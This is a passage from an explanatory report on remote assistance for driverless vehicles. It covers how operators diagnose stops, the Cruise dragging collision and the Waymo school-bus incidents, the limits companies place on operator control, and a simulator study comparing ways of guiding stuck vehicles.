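| Object is false | 100 | 95 |
| Total | 2,000 | 190 |

The road looks clear on the video in 190 cases, but something is there in 95 of them. An operator who trusts the video when the road looks clear is therefore right only half the time, even though the video is 95% reliable for both real and false objects.

Working with odds gives the same result. Before the operator looks, the odds are 19 to 1 that the object is real. A clear picture is 19 times as likely if the object is false, because it occurs in 95% of false cases and 5% of real ones. The two factors cancel, leaving even odds.

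The answer depends heavily on how many of the ADS's reports are real. When the picture shows nothing, the chance that something is there is 5% if only half of the reports are real, but 84% if 99% are. Operators need to know the share of real reports to judge what they see, but no company publishes it.

Removing false reports would also make a clear picture less reliable. Filtering in the *Ghost-FWL* tests removed about 98% of false pedestrians. If a similar improvement removed 98 of the 100 false reports in this example, the road would look clear in about 97 cases, and in 95 of those the object would be real. A clear picture would then be wrong about 98% of the time. Operators who had learned from the old software that a clear picture usually meant a clear road would need to stop relying on that.

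A second view helps if it is independent of the first. If another camera also misses 5% of real objects, but for unrelated reasons, two clear pictures reduce the chance of a real object from 50% to 5%. In practice the reasons are often related, because darkness or glare that hides an object from one camera may also hide it from the next. A different kind of sensor or a report from a passenger may therefore be more useful than a second camera.

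Dismissing a real object is the more serious mistake because it may injure someone, whereas treating a false object as real delays a trip and may block a lane. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) simulated errors in what a vehicle's software perceives. Errors in recognising objects increased the odds of an accident most, by a factor of about four, and missed objects and blind regions were among the most dangerous errors. Phantom objects can also cause harm, and the study links sudden, unnecessary braking to several incidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. That danger arises mainly in moving traffic, so waiting for a second look is less risky once a vehicle has stopped.

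Operators can also misread a picture that shows the object, as when a Waymo operator in Austin gave a wrong answer about a school bus.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

The best-documented wrong diagnosis came from a vehicle's software, not from an operator. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her and ran over her.

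Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed what followed from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds after the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging the pedestrian |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the car's movement |
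| Within 5 | Remote operators in Arizona connect to video and sound |
| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved after the collision. The software either kept a car in place after a collision or pulled it out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It pulled this car over because it had classified the impact as a side collision.

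The software had based this classification on what it was tracking just before the impact. At that point the car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar. The software had last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before contact. A wide-angle side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them after the collision but did not classify or track them.

Fault codes would not have revealed the mistake. Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the crash, found no hardware or software failure. The wheel slip was a real warning, and Koopman notes that without it the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. But the software treated the slip as a problem with the car's movement and did not link it to a person underneath.

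The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second, so no operator could have replied before it moved. Operators connected partway through the manoeuvre, but it is less clear what they understood. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise, which filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The report quotes notes from an internal interview in which one operator described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and added, "You could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not question either operator, since one declined and the other did not respond. Fortune (2024) also reported that the investigation failed to establish exactly what the remote team saw.

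The notes don't quite support Koopman's conclusion that the operators seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The bumps may have been the sound of the car running over the pedestrian, and the operators could have seen the car pull over without knowing that someone was trapped beneath it. The recordings the car sent them would not have corrected a wrong impression either. A three-second clip that arrived within seconds showed only the collision, and a 14-second clip that arrived after about three minutes left out the pullover.

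Evidence from the street was clearer. A contractor at the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, which meant that it had moved after the impact. Cruise still initially classified the crash internally as a "minor collision", based on information from its remote assistance team. At 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. The engineer had worked this out from technical data that the remote assistance centre had held long before anyone at the company interpreted it correctly.

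Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. Cruise made a narrower change, updating its software so that the car would have stayed still in these circumstances. It recalled 950 units and estimated that the old software could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

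Waymo told Markey that an alert asking operators to confirm a collision reaches them in about 100 milliseconds, but that the ADS pulls over "with or without this confirmation". Pulling over has a safety benefit, because another vehicle may hit a car that stays in a traffic lane. Waymo's software may also be better than Cruise's at detecting a person beneath the car. But if the software misjudges a collision, an operator's response can't keep the car from moving unless the car waits for it.

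### Automating the diagnosis

Researchers are trying to give operators the cause of a stop instead of a set of clues, and some of this work concerns faults outside the vehicle. *SDVDiag* (Weiß, Dettinger and Weyrich, 2025) describes a platform for diagnosing connected vehicle functions, which may depend on a chain of cloud services and local servers. The platform keeps an up-to-date graph of which function depends on which, monitors each for unusual behaviour and uses the graph to search for the root cause. It reliably detected deliberately introduced faults, which is a good test of detection, but real failures can take forms that nobody thought to introduce.

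*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle with one on-board monitor that checks the driving functions while the vehicle runs and another that looks for anomalies. If the system can't resolve a problem, it alerts a control centre, where an operator can change the driving mode or order an emergency stop. The system records data automatically when it takes a safety measure, so an investigator would not have to rely on an operator's memory.

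After an alert, the design makes the operator responsible for control and safety. In Waymo's and Aurora's remote assistance, by contrast, the automated driving system stays in charge. A correct diagnosis matters more in this design because the operator takes over relying on the cause the monitors have reported.

Software can also compare a detection with the camera image, much as an operator does. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests a method that makes a quick draft of the scene and then rechecks the parts that could change the vehicle's next action. In one recorded scene, the draft had a single oversized box around several distant vehicles, which would have made the driverless car brake hard. Rechecking the image replaced the box with one for each vehicle, and the driverless car kept its speed. In another scene, the draft missed a car parked partly in the lane with a person at its open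 boot. The second check found the parked car, and the driverless car slowed down.

Removing needless braking should reduce the number of false obstacles that reach a remote operator. The missed car shows why a second check should cover possible hazards as well as reasons to proceed. The examples come from recorded drives, so they do not show how the method would perform on a vehicle with dirty or damaged cameras.

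A monitor that reported every error would overwhelm the people using it. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* therefore recommends monitors that judge each failure against the vehicle's current plan. An error in a detected car's position can wait if the car is on the far side of the road, but not if it is in the lane the vehicle is about to enter. This would suit a control room, where an operator mainly needs to know which failure is keeping the vehicle stopped.

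The operator also needs to know when the cause of the stop is gone. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, responsibility returns to the vehicle only after the operator confirms that the problem is over. For remote driving, one expert consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* stressed that the vehicle must alert the operator when self-driving is available again. The vehicle then checks its confidence before it resumes, and the operator keeps watching until the connection ends.

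## Getting a stopped vehicle moving, or leaving it where it is

Once operators have a likely cause for a stop, their options range from waiting to sending someone to the vehicle. Options that involve more intervention take longer or leave less of the decision to the ADS, so it makes sense to start with the least intervention that suits the cause. No company has published a complete list of its operators' tools, so the sequence below combines tools from several companies.

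### From waiting to a field crew

To leave the vehicle waiting, the operator only has to judge that the stop will end by itself, as when the vehicle is in a queue, a crowd is crossing the road or a van's driver is about to return. It is also correct to wait when a police officer is holding traffic. According to Rivers, Waymo's November recall over hand signals concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for the police.

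Some vehicles wait because operators are busy with more urgent requests. Butron (2022) explained in *A Path Forward* how Motional ranks these requests. Collisions and scenes with emergency vehicles have high priority. The company also considers whether the car has a passenger, how long it has been stuck and whether it is merely in a traffic jam.

To answer a yes-or-no question, the operator has to interpret one thing, such as a sign, a gesture or a flashing light. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, quotes a question to which a Waymo car in Austin received the wrong answer: "is this a school bus with active signals?" No other kind of reply takes less work than a yes or no, but a wrong answer can send the vehicle past a signal it should obey.

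Approving the vehicle's own plan works well when the vehicle has found a way past an obstacle but is not allowed to take it on its own. The operator has to judge the whole path, including anything the ADS may have missed.

If the vehicle has no workable plan, the operator can draw a path or set waypoints, which are points for the vehicle to pass through. In Butron's example, another vehicle blocks a Motional car's way through a junction. Once it is clear that the other vehicle will not move, the car contacts an operator, who draws a path around the obstruction. In 2022 this was one of the tools Motional's operators used most. Butron expected the drawn paths to train software that would propose a path the next time, so the operator would only have to approve it.

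Rerouting a vehicle makes sense when the road is closed or flooded and there is no safe way past. Tesla's operators can change a car's waypoints or destination. Operators who reroute a car don't have to judge the obstacle, but the car needs room to turn round or reverse.

A reboot may clear a software fault, but it won't fix a physical problem such as a dirty lens or a damaged tyre. Of the seven companies, only Tesla listed reboots in its letter to Markey, and it gave no details. A car may be unable to react to its surroundings while its computers restart, and the restart may erase evidence of the fault. Operators therefore have good reason to save the fault codes first and to reboot only when the car is somewhere safe.

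A nudge moves the vehicle a short distance, for example back from a barrier or clear of a junction. The operator has to check the space the vehicle will move into, including areas the cameras show poorly. Remote driving requires continuous attention and a reliable connection. It suits a mechanically sound vehicle whose ADS cannot get it out of a bad position.

Sending a field crew is usually the slowest remedy, but it is the only one for a flat tyre, a dirty sensor that the vehicle cannot clean or a door that a passenger has left open. The crew may work for a contractor.

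### What each company allows

The table compares the limits that the seven companies described in their letters to Markey.

| Company | Advice an operator may give | Movement an operator may command directly |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information and suggestions | None |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | None |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path, or direct the car to move or stop at an unusual scene | None |
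| Nuro | "Limited, structured input" | None |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | None |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | Prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Give advice, or change the path, waypoints or destination | Nudge the car, or take direct control up to 10 mph |

Aurora cites security as its reason for letting operators only advise its trucks. The trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither its staff nor an intruder can drive one from a distance. Tesla says it allows direct control so that operators can promptly move a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for emergency workers or Tesla's field staff. Both arguments are reasonable. Direct control should leave fewer vehicles blocking a road until someone arrives, but it carries the risks of a remote driving link.

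Tesla wrote in one answer that its operators may take direct control, as a last resort, only at 2 mph or less. In another, it wrote that direct input begins only when the car is stationary. The answers conflict on whether an operator may take over a car that is still rolling at 2 mph or less.

Waymo's tool is more limited. Only specially trained members of the Event Response Team may use it, and only for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder. As of February 2026, it had not been used outside training.

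At 2 mph, a car that needs 15 m of road to reach the shoulder takes about 17 seconds, during which traffic at 65 mph covers nearly 500 m. The tool therefore helps most if approaching drivers can already see the car. Waymo has had fewer occasions to use the tool since it stopped driving on freeways in November. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company was working with state officials to return to freeways.

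These limits come from the companies' own descriptions. Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its programme in 2025. The auditors examined, among other things, whether the operators' work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. Waymo says they confirmed that its practices followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance.

### How the ADS checks advice

After comparing a suggested path with what its sensors detect, May Mobility's ADS can follow, adjust, delay or reject the suggestion. In every software release cycle, Waymo tests whether its cars can refuse unsafe suggestions.

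Direct control needs different safeguards because the operator decides how the car moves. Tesla checks the link and the car's systems, limits acceleration, and may withhold some functions depending on the car's situation. It did not tell Markey whether a car under direct control would brake by itself for an object the operator missed.

Checking an operator's advice against the sensors works well when the sensors are right, but it makes it harder to get the car moving when they detect something that is not there. Motional says its car will not proceed if the ADS detects an object in the planned path, whatever the operator suggests. A car that has stopped for a reflection would therefore not follow a suggested path straight through it.

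The operator could draw a path around the reflection if there is room. Otherwise, the operator needs a way to make the ADS ignore it, such as the reclassification tool in Zoox's patent application. The operator should get a second view before using such a tool, because a clear video picture can be wrong.

### The ROADS experiment

How an operator gives guidance affects how quickly and accurately a vehicle gets past an obstacle. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) compared three methods in a simulator. Participants chose from paths the vehicle proposed, clicked to set waypoints, or held down a mouse button and drew a trajectory.

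Each of the 23 participants guided simulated vehicles through roadworks on a three-lane road, where traffic initially travelled at about 120 km/h. With each method, they completed trials of one, two, three or four simultaneous requests, for a total of 30 requests per person. They had 120 seconds to resolve all the requests in a trial. Each vehicle had to travel 600 m and started with a path for the first 200 m. If a participant left a vehicle waiting too long, traffic built up behind it because the road markings prohibited overtaking.

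The simulated vehicles controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, but the participant had to check whether a path led out of the roadworks. The table gives average results for each method.

| Measure | Choosing a proposed path | Setting waypoints | Drawing a trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total deviation from the lane centre (lower is better) | 290 | 471 | 570 |
| Deviation adjusted for progress along the road (lower is better) | 96 | 132 | 130 |
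| Workload on a 20-point scale (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability out of 100 (higher is better) | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Usefulness (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.87 | 1.27 |
| Satisfaction (lower is better) | −1.20 | −0.52 | −0.01 |

Participants also ranked choosing a path first, setting waypoints second and drawing last. Vehicles waited least for attention when participants chose from proposed paths and most when they drew trajectories. Drawing also led to the most missed requests, and its disadvantage grew sharply when four vehicles needed help. One likely reason is that drawing takes more inputs. At the default zoom, guiding a vehicle through took at least three inputs when choosing paths, seven when setting waypoints and ten when drawing.

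Choosing a path also did best on satisfaction. The abstract describes this result as "lower satisfaction", but on the scale that Colley and colleagues used, a lower score means that people were more satisfied.

More requests increased the workload, as the next table shows. The third row divides the total deviation by the number of requests.

| Measure | One request | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
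| Total deviation from the lane centre | 168 | 355 | 566 | 686 |
| Total deviation per request | 168 | 178 | 189 | 171 |
| Deviation adjusted for progress | 100 | 117 | 134 | 125 |
| Workload | 5.5 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 9.5 |

The total deviation rose fourfold mainly because it sums the deviations of all the vehicles. The deviation per request hardly changed, and the measure adjusted for progress rose by about a quarter when the number of requests rose from one to four. Participants with more vehicles to help therefore guided each one only somewhat less accurately, but left vehicles waiting longer.

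Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be a suitable range, partly because they reported that satisfaction was highest with two. But they seem to have read the satisfaction scale backwards. Two requests scored higher than one, and a higher score on this scale means lower satisfaction.

The experiment also favoured the winning method, proposed paths, because the vehicles always offered at least one usable path. A real vehicle may request help because it has found none. Colley and colleagues therefore recommend proposed paths as the default, with waypoints as a backup. Their participants were 18 to 28 years old, had no experience of remote operation and worked without network delay. Some asked for a way to reverse the vehicle, although they already had one, so even a simple set of tools needs practice.

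### Road conditions and lost connections

Hans and Walter examined which conditions favour assistance and which favour remote driving for trucks that run between freight depots. They considered six layers of the driving environment: the road, fixed infrastructure such as signs and signals, temporary changes, moving objects, weather and visibility, and communications.

They favoured remote driving at roadworks and crash scenes, where temporary markings and people holding signs may override the usual rules. They also favoured it in poor visibility, because a person may be better at reading a snow-covered traffic light. Assistance suited rerouting ahead of bad weather and places with a weak mobile network, because advice can still be useful despite delays and short interruptions. It was generally enough at toll and weigh stations, where the main difficulty is following instructions from staff.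 Neither method helped much with moving objects, because a person seldom has time to respond.

Part of the case for remote driving depends on a person taking over while the truck is moving. Hans and Walter leave open when such a takeover would be safe. According to earlier research cited by Colley and colleagues, requiring a takeover within seconds at high speed is unsafe, and takeovers should be limited to speeds below 10 mph or to vehicles that have already pulled over. On that view, a truck would have to slow down or stop whether the operator drove it remotely or only gave it advice, although a remote driver could still take it farther once it set off again. Aurora, which Hans and Walter name as an example of this kind of trucking, gives only advice.

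The connection can also fail while an operator is guiding a vehicle through roadworks. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain and continues under an operator's guidance. If the connection then drops, the operator can no longer help, and the ADS is in a place its developers did not build it to handle. The vehicle might hit a worker, or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it from behind.

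Several of the same researchers earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road while another vehicle followed it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted. Under their assumptions, simply braking in a straight line was unsafe.

Brettin and colleagues propose that operators guide vehicles only where a dedicated on-board system can bring them to an acceptable stop without the mobile connection. This is sound, since nobody can guarantee that connection. Before sending a vehicle into roadworks, for example, an operator would need to know where it could stop inside them.

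### When standing still is dangerous

A stationary vehicle may block an ambulance or leave its passengers in the way of traffic. *When Stopping Fails* lists 11 publicly reported problems from 2022 to 2026 and relates them to weaknesses in perception, planning or control. In 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In Hollywood, a food delivery robot delayed a fire engine.

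The paper argues that stopping reduces the vehicle's own risk of a collision but may create other risks for people nearby. An ADS that accounts only for its own collision risk could stay stopped in a lane that an ambulance needs. The researchers want vehicles to respond to instructions from police and emergency workers, and see remote guidance as part of the solution.

Their list shows that stopping can do harm but not how often it does. The researchers call it a small sample, and it includes problems other than stopping, such as a car that drove away from the police. They also cite a pedestrian pinned under a tyre after a car stopped suddenly. This appears to be the Cruise collision, in which the car dragged the pedestrian because it moved again after stopping.

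Leaving a stopped vehicle where it is can be especially dangerous on a railway crossing. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a car stranded on a crossing in November 2026 while the gates were down and the warning lights were flashing. The car reversed through a gate arm to get off the tracks, damaging the barrier, but there were no reports of a train hitting it. Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, reported that local transport officials called for more control over how driverless vehicles operate after this incident and California's freeway ban.

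Breaking a barrier is normally a mistake, but here it was much less dangerous than staying on the tracks. Operators need to recognise such places before they follow the usual advice to stay put when unsure. If the vehicle cannot move, they should immediately alert the railway, the police or whoever else can stop traffic. They may also be able to make the vehicle easier to notice by sounding the horn or using the lights, which Shi and colleagues mention among the commands that some researchers class as remote intervention.

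### After a collision

After a collision, an operator has to find out where everyone is before the vehicle moves again. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a collision after which the car initially stayed where it had stopped.

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving past a queue of vehicles near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old got out of a vehicle in the queue and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, braked but hit the child, who fell and then walked to the kerb. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately.

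A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb north of the crash site, where it stayed until the police arrived. The child had minor injuries and did not need to be taken to hospital by ambulance. Waymo informed NHTSA the same day and filed its required crash report five days later.

The NTSB does not say how long the car stood in the lane or what the agent checked before moving it. The child had walked away from the car, so the agent may have been able to see on video that the way was clear. After the Cruise collision, by contrast, the pedestrian was underneath the car.

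Waymo says its cars pull over by themselves after a collision, but this one moved to the kerb with directions from the agent. The software may have kept the car still because it had detected a pedestrian, but the NTSB has not explained why this car behaved differently.

The two collisions suggest that operators should first keep the vehicle still, look for anyone beside or beneath it, and call the emergency services. If they cannot account for everyone, the vehicle should stay where it is unless another danger, such as an approaching train, is greater. Once they know the way is clear, moving the vehicle to the kerb reduces the chance of a second crash. It should then wait for the police. Moving the vehicle changes the scene, so its recordings need to preserve where it first stopped. Waymo's incident staff also document collisions with photographs, police reports and sensor logs.

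### From cause to remedy

The table matches common causes of a stop with remedies. It combines the companies' documented tools with inferences about when to use them. Operators can use only the tools their company allows. A vehicle in immediate danger takes priority, regardless of the cause.

| Cause or situation | First remedy | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger, such as a railway crossing or an ambulance that needs the lane | Use the quickest safe movement available | Alert the railway or emergency services, and have someone at the scene move the vehicle |
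| Collision | Keep still, account for everyone and call the emergency services | Leave the vehicle for the police and a field crew |
| Queue, crowd or officer holding traffic | Wait | Find out whether the vehicle has misread the scene |
| Unclear sign, signal or gesture | Answer the vehicle's question | Keep the vehicle still and consult a supervisor or someone at the scene |
| Real obstacle with a way past | Approve the vehicle's plan | Draw a path or set waypoints |
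| Closed or flooded road | Change the route | Guide the vehicle back, or send a field crew |
| False obstacle | Get a second view, then choose a path around the reported object | Reclassify the object, or send a field crew |
| Software fault | Save the fault codes and reboot in a safe place | Send a field crew |
| Dirty sensor or mechanical fault | Send a field crew | Tow the vehicle |
| Lost connection | Let the vehicle reach a safe stop by itself | Send a field crew |
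| Open door or unresponsive passenger | Speak to the passenger | Send a field crew, or call the emergency services if the passenger may be ill |

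## When the operator gives the wrong answer

Operators must read the scene correctly to choose the right remedy, and they sometimes misread it. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote operator a question about it. The operator answered incorrectly, and the car drove past the bus while students were boarding.

### The Austin school bus

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account based partly on video. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the stop signs that swing out from the side of a bus, were extended. The road has no central divider, so Texas law required oncoming drivers to stop too.

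The Waymo car, empty and heading east, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

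Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives no reason for it. If the cars did prompt it, the software may have taken them as a sign that the bus was not loading, and the agent may have drawn the same conclusion from the fourth car. Other drivers are a poor guide here because they often pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin's school district has reported thousands of stop-arm violations in a single school year, most by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

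That headline goes further than the evidence, because the NTSB has reported that the agent gave a wrong answer but has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary account leaves out how long the agent took to answer, what the video showed and whether the agent could have answered "cannot tell". The investigation opened in January 2026, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

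Markey's office used the case to ask whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither problem is likely to explain the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents with foreign licences are in the Philippines. The stop arms appear to have been out the whole time the car was waiting, so an outdated picture would probably have shown them too. The case shows that an agent in the United States can misjudge a school bus in good light, although one case cannot show that overseas agents are just as reliable.

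### Two ways to pass a school bus

Waymo had already recalled its cars for passing school buses, but that fault had a different cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that it designed its ADS to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. In a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, Waymo changed how the ADS predicts other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the ADS sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road.

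Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a bus with its signals on over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The January car stopped and requested remote assistance, which suggests that the ADS no longer had its earlier reason to drive on, but that the agent's answer gave it a new one. Changing how the software weighs its priorities does not protect against a wrong answer from a remote agent unless the software also checks that answer.

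Violations continued after the update. Austin's school district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

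The public figures do not separate violations that followed an operator's answer from those in which the ADS drove on by itself. If most of the later cases involved operators, Waymo would need to change its questions, its training or the weight its software gives to replies. After the January incident, the company worked with the school district to test its cars around buses and learn more about stop-arm lighting. Those tests could help the ADS recognise active signals without an operator's help.

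### A red light and a tree stump

A similar mistake occurred in January 2024, when a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, according to Koopman's article on remote assistants. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car. There were no reports of injuries.

The car did not have to hit the moped to cause harm. An ADS may brake in time to avoid a collision and still frighten another road user into falling. A company that judged the operator's answer only by whether the car hit something would miss that harm.

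In Tesla's cases, the operators were driving the cars remotely. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described a crash report that Tesla filed with NHTSA about a Model Y in Houston. The car had stopped on a dead-end residential street. An operator took control, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph.

At that speed, latency alone probably does not explain the collision. The operator may not have seen the stump, or may have misjudged where the car would go on the slope. The crash happened well below Tesla's 10 mph limit for direct control, which reduces the damage from a mistake but does not improve the operator's view of the ground.

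This was the first report in which Tesla listed the driver as "remote" on NHTSA's form. Two earlier incidents, in July 2025 and January 2026, also involved remote intervention, but a researcher who searched NHTSA's data by that field alone would miss them.

Markey had asked all seven companies to describe any crash or near-miss to which remote assistance contributed. Only Motional answered directly, saying it had had none. Waymo, writing five weeks after the Austin incident, treated the information as confidential, as did May Mobility. Aurora repeated that its specialists only give advice. Zoox referred to the crash reports it files with NHTSA, and Nuro said it had driven 1.7 million miles without an at-fault incident. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter of 26 March, although two of its three known incidents had already taken place.

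The known cases of operators giving wrong answers come mostly from regulators and outside observers, and they are unlikely to be typical. Koopman points out that most reports of Waymo cars passing school buses come from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras. If no camera records a wrong answer's effects and no crash follows, the error would normally be visible only in the company's own logs.

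### Why operators misjudge a scene

Operators make mistakes partly because understanding a new scene takes time. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, participants placed the cars they had seen on a map of the road and judged how fast each one was moving relative to their own. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

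The experiment studied drivers taking back control from an automated car, but its task of watching a road on a monitor is close to what a remote operator does. Its results suggest that an operator who replies within a few seconds doesn't yet have a full picture of moving traffic. Many questions don't require one. An operator can see that a lane is full of cones without knowing how fast the other cars are going. Approving a path across moving traffic is harder, and the operator then depends more on the ADS to choose a safe moment.

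The wording of a question can also mislead. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and a "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, that its signals are off, or that the agent could not see any signals. A school bus's lamps flash, so they may look dark at a quick glance or in a poor picture. The question also leaves out the stop arms, which stay extended, and the fact that the car may drive on after a "No". Two separate questions would be clearer, with a "cannot tell" option that keeps the car stopped.

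Time pressure can make wrong answers more likely. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time, and Motional measures how long its operators take to connect and resolve a request. A quick answer improves safety when a car is blocking a lane. But a company can time every answer automatically, whereas it learns that an answer was wrong only if someone reviews the session or the result attracts attention. Waymo's team leads review a sample of events, and the company withdraws an agent's certification immediately after it finds a mistake. These checks encourage care, but mistakes outside the sample can go unnoticed.

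Many requests also turn out not to need a reply, so an agent may learn that the answer seldom matters. In other fields, people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images similar to baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

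Whether this happens in control rooms depends on the mix of requests, which no company publishes. If nearly every bus that prompts a request from a Waymo car has its signals off, "No" will almost always be right, and agents will be more likely to miss the exception. Companies could test for this by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the queue, as airports do with images of fake weapons. They would have to show the recordings when no vehicle was waiting for help.

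Even very accurate operators would regularly make mistakes in a large fleet. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that each answers 20 requests an hour and gets one in 10,000 wrong. Together they would answer 33,600 requests a day and make three or four mistakes. Most would probably do no harm, because the car would resolve the question itself or the answer would make little difference. In the remaining cases, safety would depend on how the ADS responded to the wrong answer.

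### Whether the ADS can reject bad advice

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. Nuro, for example, designed its ADS to override input "that could create a risk to safety". If these safeguards work, an operator's mistake may delay a trip but should not endanger anyone.

Koopman disagrees, and argues in his article on remote assistants that an operator's decision counts as driving if it can harm other road users, whatever controls the operator has. Examples include deciding whether a shape in the road is a person or a trick of the light, and whether a car may move after a collision. He regards these as driving decisions that companies have handed to a person while describing them as advice.

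He illustrates this with the 2023 Cruise collision. If the car had waited for an operator before pulling over, and the operator had told it to go ahead, most people would have considered the operator at least partly to blame.

The companies and Koopman are partly talking about different kinds of advice. When an operator suggests a path, the ADS can compare it with what the sensors detect and reject the path if someone is in the way. But the ADS requests help with a signal because it cannot interpret it confidently, so it may have no better information to check the operator's answer against. The table applies this distinction to several kinds of advice, with entries inferred from how the companies describe their systems.

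| Operator's advice | What the ADS can check | What depends on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Follow this path | Whether a person, vehicle or barrier is in it | Whether traffic rules or people directing traffic allow it |
| The cones close the left lane | Where the cones are | What an unusual layout means |
| The bus's signals are off | Whether the road beside the bus is clear | Whether the car must stay stopped |
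| The traffic light is green | Whether cross traffic is in view | Who has the right of way |
| The shape ahead is a shadow | Whether another sensor detects an object there | Whether to trust that sensor or the picture |
| The car may move after a collision | Whether the space ahead is clear | Whether someone is trapped out of the sensors' view |

Waymo's letter to Markey described regular tests involving unsafe "path suggestions" but did not mention a similar test for wrong answers to questions. The Austin case therefore contradicts Waymo's broader assurance that the car would ignore bad advice, but not its most specific claim.

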